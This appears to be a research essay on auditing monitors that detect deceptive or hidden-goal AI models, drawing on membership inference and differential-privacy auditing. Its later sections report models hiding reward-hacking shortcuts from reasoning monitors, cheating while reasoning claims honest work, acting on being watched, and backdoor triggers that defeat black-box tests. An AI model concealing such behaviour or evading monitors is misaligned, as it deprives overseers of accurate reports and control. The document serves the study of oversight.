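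In a version of LiRA for monitoring, model organisms would replace shadow models. An overseer would train many copies of a model, some with a hidden property and some without, and run the same transcript through all of them. The monitor would score each copy's activations, and the overseer would compare the suspect model's score with the scores of the two groups.

One variant of LiRA needs less compute because it uses only the "out" models. It measures how unusual the target's score is among them. Suppose a monitor scores a suspect model's denial of fraud at 2.0 and its denial of a preference for certain recipes at 1.0. Suppose also that honest copies of the model average 1.8 on the fraud text and −1.0 on the recipe text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. About a third of honest copies would score above 2.0 on fraud, so that score is ordinary. The recipe score is four standard deviations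 above the average and deserves investigation, but a single threshold of 1.5 would flag only the denial of fraud.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have already done parts of this. They compared two models that deny the same goal, one with the property and one without it. One model of each kind is enough to show a difference but not to measure how much scores vary among honest models. They also calibrate each transcript against itself by adding a question and comparing the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels out anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally.

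AuditBench has a larger supply of organisms, with 56 that cover 14 hidden behaviours. For any one behaviour, an overseer would have four organisms with it and 52 without it. Carlini and colleagues had 128 shadow models trained with the target example and 128 trained without it. AuditBench's organisms also share a few base models, so their scores could vary too little, for much the same reason that Jälkö and colleagues give for shadow models.

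The full method remains an analogy, and an imperfect one. Two groups of shadow models differ systematically only in whether they trained on one example. Training a model to have a hidden goal changes much else, so the honest copies would need an equal amount of training on something harmless. Scores are also harder to compare across models. A probability of 98% for the right answer means the same thing in every model, but Hollinsworth and colleagues had to train a separate probe for each model organism, and a score of 2.0 from one probe needn't mean the same as 2.0 from another. The most serious difference is that an attacker can imitate the target's training, whereas nobody knows what kind of training would give a deployed model a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues warn that lying could emerge at any stage of training and that each route might leave different internal signs.

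Methods have transferred between membership inference and a similar task, detecting text written by a language model. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) prove that the best test for both tasks is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability in human writing. The proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. In experiments with real models, methods that did well on one task tended to do well on the other (rank correlation of about 0.7), and the best method for both was a detector of machine-written text. Both tasks depend on how likely the text is under the model. A lie can be as likely as the truth, so this result gives no reason to expect the same scores to detect deception.

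### Tests that a blind classifier can pass

To test a membership attack, researchers need members and non-members that differ only in membership. Someone training the model can easily get these by holding back a random part of the data. They are hard to get for a large model that a company has already trained on web text, so researchers have assembled sets of likely members and likely non-members afterwards.

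Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked eight such datasets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their classifiers never consulted a trained model. Some looked for dates, and others counted words or searched for rare phrases. On all eight datasets, they beat the best published attack. Five of the results show how the labels leaked:

| Dataset | What gave the label away | Best attack | Blind baseline |
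|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members date from before 2017, non-members from 2023 or later | 43.2% | 94.4% |
| ArXiv, one month | Papers that cite only old work are members | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| Multi-Webdata | Captions come from different collections | 40.3% | 83.5% |
| LAION-MI | Translated captions lack certain characters | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members are from an older collection of books | 18.8% | 59.6% |

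The percentages are true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, or 5% for WikiMIA.

The word-counting classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same dataset. But on WikiMIA, a rule that only checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 caught 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. Careful matching didn't remove all such clues. LAION-MI contains members and non-members chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but a few unusual captions could still be identified as one or the other, and those cases matter most at a low false positive rate.

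When a blind baseline succeeds, the test can't show whether an attack extracted information from the model or only recognised old text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test, using open models whose developers have published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Text the model processed before a given copy was saved counts as a member, and text it processed later counts as a non-member. Both come from the same distribution, so their dates and wording shouldn't give the label away. Wang and colleagues used this method to test half a dozen published attacks on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

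### Blind baselines for deception

Deception datasets can leak their labels through topic or wording. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes linear probes that separated deceptive from honest answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes also partly responded to scenarios about deception in which nobody was deceiving anyone. A classifier that only counts words might do well on such data by using words like "fraud" and "conceal".

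The lesson from membership inference needs adjusting because text is sometimes legitimate evidence of a lie. If a text monitor catches a contextual falsehood, which the conversation itself exposes, its success doesn't mean the test is faulty. Testers therefore need two baselines, which should both be trained on the same data as the probe. A crude baseline using only word counts, length or topic can expose shortcuts, while comparing the probe with a capable text monitor can show what the activations add. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on the FIBS dataset and tested them on other material, so the matching crude baseline would be a word counter trained on FIBS and tested on that same material.

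In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each answer for falsehood from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But Haiku had assigned the labels by reading the text, so a text monitor with the same knowledge could have reproduced them perfectly. The researchers have in mind an overseer whose only available models share the censorship and would not flag the false statements. Even that overseer might classify the answers well using a list of official phrases, since answers at the two extremes probably differ in wording.

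Another of their tests controls for topic more tightly. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint that favoured a different answer, and sampled until they had one response that kept the original answer and one that switched. Both responses in a pair address the same question, so the topic can't reveal which one is the lie. The chosen answer could still reveal it, because a reader who knows the subject would usually recognise the wrong one. The comparison of two models that deny the same goal avoids this problem too, because a blind classifier should do no better than chance on it.

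If the text can't be kept identical, testers can subtract what it reveals. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim did this in a 2025 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. They compared a monitor that could see a probe's output for each token with one that could not, and scored the probe by the improvement, or boost. They called the boosts from existing probes "weak but encouraging". A telltale word that helps both monitors equally doesn't increase the boost. But a weak text-only monitor will miss some telltale words, and the boost will then be too high.

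The improvement can also disappear in a different kind of test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, on AuditBench, text-based tools with additional scaffolding beat tools that used the models' internals, and that tools that worked in isolation sometimes failed when an AI investigator had to use them.

### Can a score prove intent?

Some researchers have proposed using membership inference in court, to prove that a company trained a model on an author's work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this can't work for ordinary data. To convince a judge, the author needs to know the false positive rate, which is the chance that a model trained without the work would look just as familiar with it:

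FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for models f trained without x,

where x is the work, T is the test score and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. Estimating this rate requires a sample of models trained without x. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data, and training even one more large model is too expensive. The null hypothesis, that the model did not train on x, therefore can't be sampled.

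The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that can't have been in the model's training data. This gives the false positive rate for one model across many texts, but the author needs the rate for one text across many models. Zhang and colleagues show that these rates can differ greatly. Suppose that half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other text outside the training data is 1. A test that classifies a text as training data when its loss is below 0.5 would have a false positive rate of zero on the other texts, but it would be wrong about x for half of all models trained without it.

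Comparing the work with unpublished alternatives also fails to show whether a model trained on the work. Even if J.K. Rowling had chosen between the names "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" at random, a model that never trained on her books would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter". Publishing the books led to reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction that use the name, and these are in the training data too.

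The argument also applies to claims about intent, in some ways more strongly. Suppose a probe gives a high score when a deployed model denies having a hidden goal. Before treating the score as evidence against the model, an overseer needs to know how often the same model without the goal would score that high. The model's honest answers on other subjects can't establish this, because a model with no hidden goal may still have unusual activations when asked about its goals. Something like the Harry Potter problem can also arise. If the training data included many texts about AI systems with secret plans, a question about hidden goals could activate those ideas in a model that has no such goal. It is also unclear what "the same model without the goal" means. A developer can remove a book from a training set, but there is no corresponding data to remove for a goal that emerged from training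 as a whole.

How much this matters depends on how the monitor is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit. In that case, a high score is only a reason to investigate, and an overseer can judge the monitor by how often the investigations find something. The strong hope is that lie detectors will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". Such claims require error rates for that particular model, and Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

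Unlike authors who sue them, developers have the training data and can repeat part of the training. If a developer suspects that one late stage of training produced a hidden goal, it can run that stage several times with and without the suspect data and compare the probe's scores. The runs without the data would directly sample the scores expected under the null hypothesis, but the developer can only test causes it has thought of.

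Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof, including randomly chosen canaries and the word-for-word extraction of long passages, which a model would almost never produce by chance. An equivalent for hidden goals would be a detail too specific to guess. For example, if a model under questioning said it had been trained to promote Bird Labs, the fictional cloud provider, that would be strong evidence about its training, because it would be unlikely to name that company by chance. But it wouldn't show that the model was pursuing the goal in any particular answer.

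## How strong a claim can an audit of a monitor certify?

An auditor who tosses a coin to decide whether to plant each canary can compare the planted canaries with the rest, which avoids the problem of the unknown false positive rate. Auditors of differential privacy use such canaries to calculate, at a stated level of confidence, a minimum for how much an algorithm reveals. Testers could audit a monitor in much the same way by planting hidden properties in language models, but the result would support a narrower claim than a privacy audit does.

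### From error rates to epsilon

An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. A small positive δ, often 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions. For example, in randomized response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, each person gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1.

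An audit uses the definition in reverse. Let S be all the outputs that lead an attacker to guess that the record was in the data. The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), so

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 100 cases with a planted property and 5 of 100 clean cases. With δ set to zero, the formula gives ln 10, or about 2.3.

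This figure does not account for chance. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that an attack with a single correct identification and no false alarms would imply an infinite ε, and that two more trials could reduce the estimate to zero. Auditors therefore replace the observed rates with Clopper–Pearson limits, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The lower limit on the true positive rate is 41.4%, the rate at which 50 or more flags in 100 cases would occur only 5% of the time. The upper limit on the false positive rate is 10.2%, the rate at which 5 or fewer flags would occur only 5% of the time. The certified value is ln(0.414/0.102), or about 1.4. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), these limits are usually more conservative than their stated confidence requires.

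Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be only 90% confident that both are right. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted error among the limits. With 97.5% confidence in each, the limits become 39.8% and 11.3%, and ε falls to about 1.3.

The sample size also restricts what an audit can certify. A monitor that made no mistakes on the 200 cases would get a value of only about 3.5 from separate 95% limits on its two error rates, because a true false positive rate of 3% could still produce no false alarms in 100 clean cases. With 10,000 cases of each kind, the maximum would be about 8.1.

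The limits are valid only if the tester chooses the threshold before seeing the test results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen blindly may give a needlessly weak bound. Testers usually solve this by choosing the threshold on separate data.

Even a valid ε is a poor summary of a monitor. A monitor that flags 1% of planted cases and 0.1% of clean ones has the same point value of ε, ln 10, as one that flags 50% and 5%. Privacy engineers can reasonably treat the two alike, because either result shows that the algorithm can expose someone, but an overseer using the first monitor would miss 99% of the planted cases. An audit of a monitor should therefore certify both rates. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers are deceptive and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, true and false positive rates of 39.8% and 11.3%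 would still reduce expected harm by the equivalent of about 0.09 false alarms per answer, compared with 0.20 at the observed rates.

### Many canaries in one training run

A traditional privacy audit trains a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without one canary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the repeated runs with many canaries:

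1. Toss a fair coin for each canary and add it to the training data if the coin lands heads.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary. Guess that those with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not, and abstain on the rest.
4. Find the largest ε that the number of correct guesses rules out.

The last step relies on a theorem about the number of correct guesses out of r. If the algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, this number is no more likely to reach any given total than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Randomized response reaches this limit exactly.

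Suppose the coins select 100 of 200 canaries, and the scores separate them as in the earlier example. Guessing about all 200 gives 145 correct answers, which certifies an ε of only 0.7. If the auditor had instead committed to guessing only that the 55 highest-scoring canaries were in the data, 50 of the 55 guesses would be correct, which certifies an ε of about 1.5. Abstaining on the other 145 helps because the auditor has little evidence about them.

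Steinke and colleagues tested the method on DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. DP-SGD limits how much each example can change the model in one step and adds random noise to the total change. For an image classifier with a proved ε of at most 4, the audit showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) explains the limits of such audits by treating each coin toss as a bit sent through a noisy channel. The training algorithm is the channel, and the auditor's guess is the received bit. If δ is zero, the guess can carry at most 1 − h(1/(1 + e^ε)) bits about the coin, where h is the binary entropy function from Fano's inequality. At an ε of 1, this is 0.16 bits, which corresponds to the earlier limit of about 73% on an attacker's accuracy.

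Extra canaries are useful only if the auditor can separate their effects. Xiang and colleagues prove that if a guess about one canary also depends on which others are present, the error rate can't reach its theoretical minimum. If an algorithm sums vectors and adds independent noise to each coordinate, an auditor can give each canary its own coordinate. But if there are far more canaries than coordinates, the canaries share noise, and a single run may not provide enough independent evidence.

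Keinan and colleagues give three examples of algorithms with no privacy protection at all that a one-run audit would barely distinguish from perfectly private ones:

- **Name and Shame** publishes one randomly chosen record. This exposes one person completely but gives the auditor no information about the other canaries.
- **All or Nothing** usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the whole dataset. If it does so 1% of the time, the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%.
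- **XOR** takes records that are each 0 or 1 and publishes only whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other records could work out the last one, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any single record.

Adding canaries can improve an audit's bound even when they interfere with one another. In a simulation of DP-SGD with a proved ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues obtained an average bound of 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight, because more canaries gave the auditor more chances of a confident guess. Adding still more eventually made the bound worse. They reduced this interference by telling the auditor the correct answer after each guess, so that the auditor could account for that canary's effect on the others.

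### Why the audit and the proof disagree

The gap between an audited ε and a proved one can come from a loose proof, weak statistics or badly chosen canaries. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that better statistics can narrow the gap. For DP-SGD with a proved ε of 8, two earlier one-run methods certified about 3.3 and 4.7. Their method certified about 6.7 by using the canaries' full scores instead of reducing each to a yes-or-no guess. It assumes the scores follow normal distributions, which they prove is a good approximation for DP-SGD under certain conditions.

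The choice of canaries can matter just as much. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pixels of canary images to make them easier to detect, which more than doubled the certified ε in some settings. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a system that generates synthetic text from users' private records and has a proved ε of 1.695. Their best attacks certified an ε of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.68 on another when the canary was a real user, and about 1.1 on both when it was an artificial user whose records were random strings.

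A low audited value is weak evidence of privacy. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) periodically removed the training examples that looked most unusual to the model, a group that typically includes canaries. The audited ε fell to nearly zero, while the proved ε stayed the same. They conclude that either the filtered algorithm really is more private than the proof can show, or existing audits miss some of its leakage. They call the audited value a "moving target" because a better attack could raise it.

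Audits are most conclusive when they contradict a claim. Xiang and colleagues audited a flawed variant of DP-SGD that divided each example's contribution by the batch size before limiting it instead of after, which made the noise much too small for the claimed guarantee. The certified lower bound on ε was higher than the claimed value, so the claim had to be wrong.

### Planting hidden properties

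None of these papers audits an AI monitor, so applying their methods to one is an analogy. For each case, a tester would toss a coin to decide whether to plant a hidden property, run the model, and have the monitor guess from the activations whether the property was planted. Planting it through an instruction would take the least compute, because each case would need only one short run, so the tester could run thousands. The instruction would have to be hidden from the overseer, because the activations add no information for an overseer who can see everything that went into them. The tester would still have to check that the instruction had produced the property, because a model told to deceive may only be role-playing.

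Planting a property through training takes far more compute, so the one-run method is attractive. A tester could prepare 200 possible secrets, train one model to conceal a random half of them, and question it about all 200. Interference would be a serious problem, because learning to conceal 100 secrets might make the model evasive about everything, including the 100 it had never learned. The result would also apply to only one model.

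The larger difficulty is that an overseer needs a different kind of conclusion than a privacy auditor does. Differential privacy guarantees a limit for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a single pair that exceeds the limit disproves the guarantee. A privacy auditor can therefore search for the most detectable canary and draw a valid conclusion about the whole algorithm. An overseer wants to know whether a monitor catches hidden properties in general, and success with the most detectable property shows only that the monitor can catch that one.

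The detection rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on eight model organisms show how much these conclusions can differ. Assuming a false positive rate of 2%, the point values for ε are 3.9 at the highest detection rate (94%), 3.0 at the median (40%) and 0.9 at the lowest (5%). A privacy auditor would report 3.9, because ε describes the worst leak. An overseer who relied on that figure would miss 95% of the lies told by the organism that is hardest to detect.

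Overseers should therefore choose canaries by the opposite standard, making them at least as hard to detect as the properties they are worried about. Random strings are good canaries for Aketi and colleagues because they bring a privacy audit closer to the worst case. The equivalent in a test of a monitor would be a bizarre hidden goal that leaves obvious traces in the activations, which would make the monitor look better than it is. One weakness of one-run audits also matters less here. Keinan and colleagues criticize these audits for measuring exposure for the average record and the typical output, but an overseer wants to know how a monitor performs in typical cases as well as in the worst ones.

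Collecting more transcripts from one organism makes the error rates for that organism more precise, but the organism still counts as only one example of a hidden goal. If a monitor reliably detected all 14 hidden behaviours in AuditBench, and these were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, we could be 95% confident that it reliably detects at least 81% of such behaviours. But nobody can draw a random sample, because nobody has a list of the hidden goals that training might produce. The audit can certify only that properties like the planted ones, planted in the same way, were detectable at the measured rates.

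### Certifying a false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is easier to certify because the overseer needs only clean cases that resemble deployment cases. Gao uses a statistical rule that sets the threshold and certifies it with the same data. The tester scores m independent clean cases, sets the threshold at the highest score, and raises an alarm only when a new case scores above it.

The certificate fails if the true false-alarm rate at that threshold exceeds the target, here 5%. For that to happen, all m scores must have fallen outside the top 5% of the distribution of clean scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. With 58 cases, this is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. With 59 it is 4.8%, so 59 is the minimum. In general, certifying a rate α with 95% confidence requires

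m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α),

which is 29 cases for a 10% rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With more cases than the minimum, the tester can use a lower threshold, such as the second-highest of 100 scores for a 5% rate. The data determine the threshold's value, but the tester fixes its rank in advance, so the method avoids the selection bias that affects privacy audits.

The certificate says nothing about how many unsafe cases the monitor will catch. A monitor that gives random scores can get the same certificate.

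The false-alarm rate also depends on whether a case is a single step or a whole task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step of an agent's task, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, over ten independent steps, and 64% over 20. If the steps are not independent, the chance over ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever occur in the same task. Testing more individual steps can't determine the rate per task, because that rate depends on how false alarms cluster within tasks.

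To keep the false-alarm rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5% if the steps were independent. Certifying that rate would take 585 independent safe steps. Gao avoids assuming that steps are independent by giving each case the highest score among its safe opportunities for an alarm. The method then needs only 59 independent cases, however closely the scores within each case are related.

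### Four benchmarks

Gao applied this method to four benchmarks and considered a monitor useful as an alarm only if it caught at least 80% of positive cases. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with features of the text:

| Benchmark | What the monitor predicts | Clean cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Caught at the 5% threshold | Caught at the 10% threshold | False alarms at the 10% threshold |
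|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a planted malicious instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail at its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

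None of the monitors reached 80%, but they failed for different reasons. On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 independent clean cases were too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so the monitor had to abstain. It raised no false alarms only because it could not raise any alarms, and Gao does not count this as a success.

AgentDojo had enough cases to set a threshold, but the test cases differed from the ones used to set it. The 10% threshold came with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. In the test, a monitor using activations alone raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but its main assumption, that the two sets shared a distribution, was false.

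A secondary version of the AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold. The AUROC measured how well it ranked individual attempts, while the alarm test measured whether it caught at least one unsafe attempt in each case. The threshold was the second-highest score from 100 clean cases, so at least two of those cases must have included a safe attempt that scored as high as any unsafe attempt in the test. Two such cases can make an alarm useless at a strict threshold while barely affecting the AUROC. At the 10% threshold, the monitor caught four of the 38.

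Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases. It had only 38, so Gao labels its support insufficient. But the monitor detected none of the 38, which puts the 95% upper limit on its detection rate at 7.6%. Two more cases could hardly have changed the finding that the monitor performs poorly at that threshold.

The number of attempts per case also changed the results. At the 5% threshold, a monitor that used only the text caught 5% of unsafe cases with ten attempts each but 36% with one attempt each. The 36% figure comes from only 14 unsafe cases. An operator whose agent makes a single attempt would need a separate threshold and test.

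A monitor with a higher AUROC was not always better at low false positive rates. In an exploratory experiment on LASR, Gao trained a version of the activation monitor to perform well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% threshold reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

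Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. At the 5% threshold, adding activations to the text features raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. The four benchmarks were not a random sample of tasks, and both agent tests used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Those two tests had too few cases to validate an alarm or to show that a monitor with more data would fail.

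## Do the guarantees hold if the model can change what it reveals?

Every leakage figure and certified error rate applies to one model on one range of inputs. Gao's threshold for AgentDojo produced too many false alarms once the inputs changed. Further training can also change the model, possibly in ways that hide the property the overseer is looking for. A guarantee still holds after such a change only if it is based on some limit on how the model can change.

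### What an attacker model specifies

An attacker model is a written set of assumptions about an opponent's goals, access, knowledge and computing power, and about whether it adapts to the defence. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's description of Bob is one example, and in monitoring the overseer takes Bob's place. Usable information models a Bob who can use only particular predictors.

Describing the observer is enough if the model is passive. If training rewards the model for going unflagged, the model's side needs an attacker model as well:

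| | Passive model | Model trained with a reward for going unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Its task only | Its task, and avoiding alarms |
| Access | None to the monitor | Rewards that depend on the monitor's verdicts |
| Knowledge | None about the monitor | Whatever the rewards reveal about the monitor, plus anything the training text says about monitoring |
| Computing power | One run per answer | A whole training process, which can compare millions of answers |
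| Adaptation | None, so the channel stays fixed | Each training step can change the channel |

The right-hand column can apply even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. If unflagged answers earn more reward, training makes whatever produced them more common, whether that was honesty or concealment. But some models do reason about monitors. In one example from OpenAI, a model told not to write code considered doing so anyway, then noted that "they will know because I'm executing code via functions" and decided to obey.

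### A minimum over every possible channel

Let W(a | y) be the channel, the probability of activations a when the hidden property has the value y. Mutual information depends only on the channel and the base rate:

I(Y; A) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_a W(a | y) log₂ [W(a | y) / p(a)], where p(a) = Σ_y p(y) W(a | y).

Training replaces W with a new channel, and the formula does not relate the new channel's leakage to the old one's. Suppose half of answers are lies, and one number in the activations is +1 for every lie and −1 for every honest answer. The leakage is 1 bit. Further training might make that number depend only on prompt length, which is unrelated to lying, and the leakage would be zero. Training might instead reverse the sign, which would leave the leakage at 1 bit but make a probe fitted before the change wrong every time.

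What an overseer can count on therefore depends on whether they can retrain the monitor. Let G(d, W) be the accuracy of monitor d on channel W, and let C be the set of all channels that the model could adopt. An overseer who has to choose the monitor in advance is sure of only

max over d of min over W in C of G(d, W).

An overseer who can retrain it after every change is sure of

min over W in C of max over d of G(d, W),

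which is never smaller. If C contains just the original channel and the reversed one, the guaranteed accuracy is 50% without retraining and 100% with it. Retraining takes new labelled examples from the changed model, though, and an overseer may not realise that they are needed.

If C also contains a channel whose activations have nothing to do with lying, both guarantees fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A useful guarantee has to exclude such channels, and the model's behaviour excludes some of them. If its response R depends on Y, the activations A that produce R must carry at least as much information about Y as R does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which gives I(Y; A) ≥ I(Y; R) for every channel that preserves the behaviour. For example, to sabotage a task only under some hidden condition, a model must compute whether the condition holds. However, this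 minimum covers only what an ideal observer could also learn from the response, so the activations might only provide an earlier warning.

The channel can change even if the weights don't, because it averages over the prompts that the model receives. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies about finance and 10% of lies about medicine. If 90% of the lies in the test set are about finance and the rest are about medicine, the probe catches 82% of all the lies. If deployment reverses the proportions, it catches 18%. A user who chooses the prompts can cause this shift deliberately.

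Differential privacy avoids this problem by covering every possible dataset, which engineers can guarantee only because they design the mechanism.

### Evidence that training moves the channel

The clearest evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a misapplied penalty put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts (ways of earning reward without properly doing the task) that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

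A monitor that caught every shortcut the reasoning mentioned, and no others, would have gone from catching 88.8% of all shortcuts to catching 63.6%. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, so an overseer who only counted incriminating remarks would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty, remarks about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though this evidence comes from only one small run and one comparison.

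Anwar and colleagues saw a larger effect when they rewarded innocent verdicts directly. But reasoning can become misleading without any pressure to look innocent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original output probabilities. These models learned to cheat while their reasoning described actually solving the problem.

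Some ways of training a model can also weaken activation monitors, and it would help to know in advance which ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. If developers used it to study a model's tendency to leave shortcuts unmentioned, they might learn which rewards to avoid.

### Can testing rule out a hidden change?

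After a change, an overseer could test the model's behaviour again. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how little such tests can establish if the tester sees only outputs. The theorem compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a share p₀ of test inputs but at least a share p₁ of inputs in deployment, and L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any method of estimating the harm in deployment has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

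(p₁L / 4)(1 − p₀)^m.

If triggers make up exactly p₀ of the test inputs, the chance that none of m tests includes a trigger is (1 − p₀)^m, and in that case the two models give the same results. Suppose one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, half of all deployment inputs are triggers, and L is 1. After 100 tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen no triggers. The two models' expected harms differ by 0.5, and the average error is at least 0.11 for one of them. The tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

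Choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't help against the worst possible triggers. For that case, Srivastava proves a minimum error of (p₀L / 4)(1 − mp₀), which is about 0.0002 in the example. The figure is low because the triggers in this proof are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. Undetectable backdoors also exist in theory under standard cryptographic assumptions. All these results concern worst cases, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces such models.

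A probe could get around these limits if it recognises from the activations that an input is a trigger. What matters then is how accurate the probe is. Srivastava measures this by γ, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If a share q of deployed inputs sets off the probe, the share that really are triggers is

p = (q − false positive rate) / γ.

A monitor that flags 50% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones has a γ of 0.45. If it flags 5.45% of all answers, which is 0.45 percentage points above the 5% expected if every answer were honest, then 0.45% / 0.45 = 1% of all answers are deceptive. The number of answers needed for a given precision grows with 1/γ². By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 91,000 answers are enough to estimate the rate of deception to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For a probe that flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest answers,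 about 22,000 are enough.

This correction takes the probe's accuracy as given, but that accuracy is a property of the channel, which training can change. Suppose further training lowers the true positive rate from 50% to 10% without the overseer's knowledge. If 1% of answers are still deceptive, the monitor now flags 5.05% of all answers, and the formula gives a deception rate of 0.11%. The overseer would wrongly conclude that deception had fallen by almost 90%, because the probe now detects less of it.

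Srivastava also gives a sample size for using a probe to estimate total harm in deployment, but the proof contains an error that matters when triggers are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers, every trigger causes a harm of 1, other inputs cause none, and the probe classifies both kinds of input correctly 90% of the time. The formula then gives an average harm per trigger of 0.09 instead of 1. The error does not affect the correction for the share of triggers.

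### Three systems with explicit attacker models

Three papers state who the opponent is and what it can do. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, study an AI agent that might leak private data to another agent. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, try to stop agents from giving away passwords and other credentials. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, use a secret key to detect harmful responses.

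| | Private data in messages | Credentials | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The agent that sends the messages | An outsider who plants instructions in text that the agent reads | A user who wants harmful responses |
| Knowledge | The private data | That monitors exist, but not their thresholds or probe weights | The base model and the monitoring method, but not the key |
| Main limit | None on how messages depend on the data | Can't alter the model or the monitor | Can't query the monitor |
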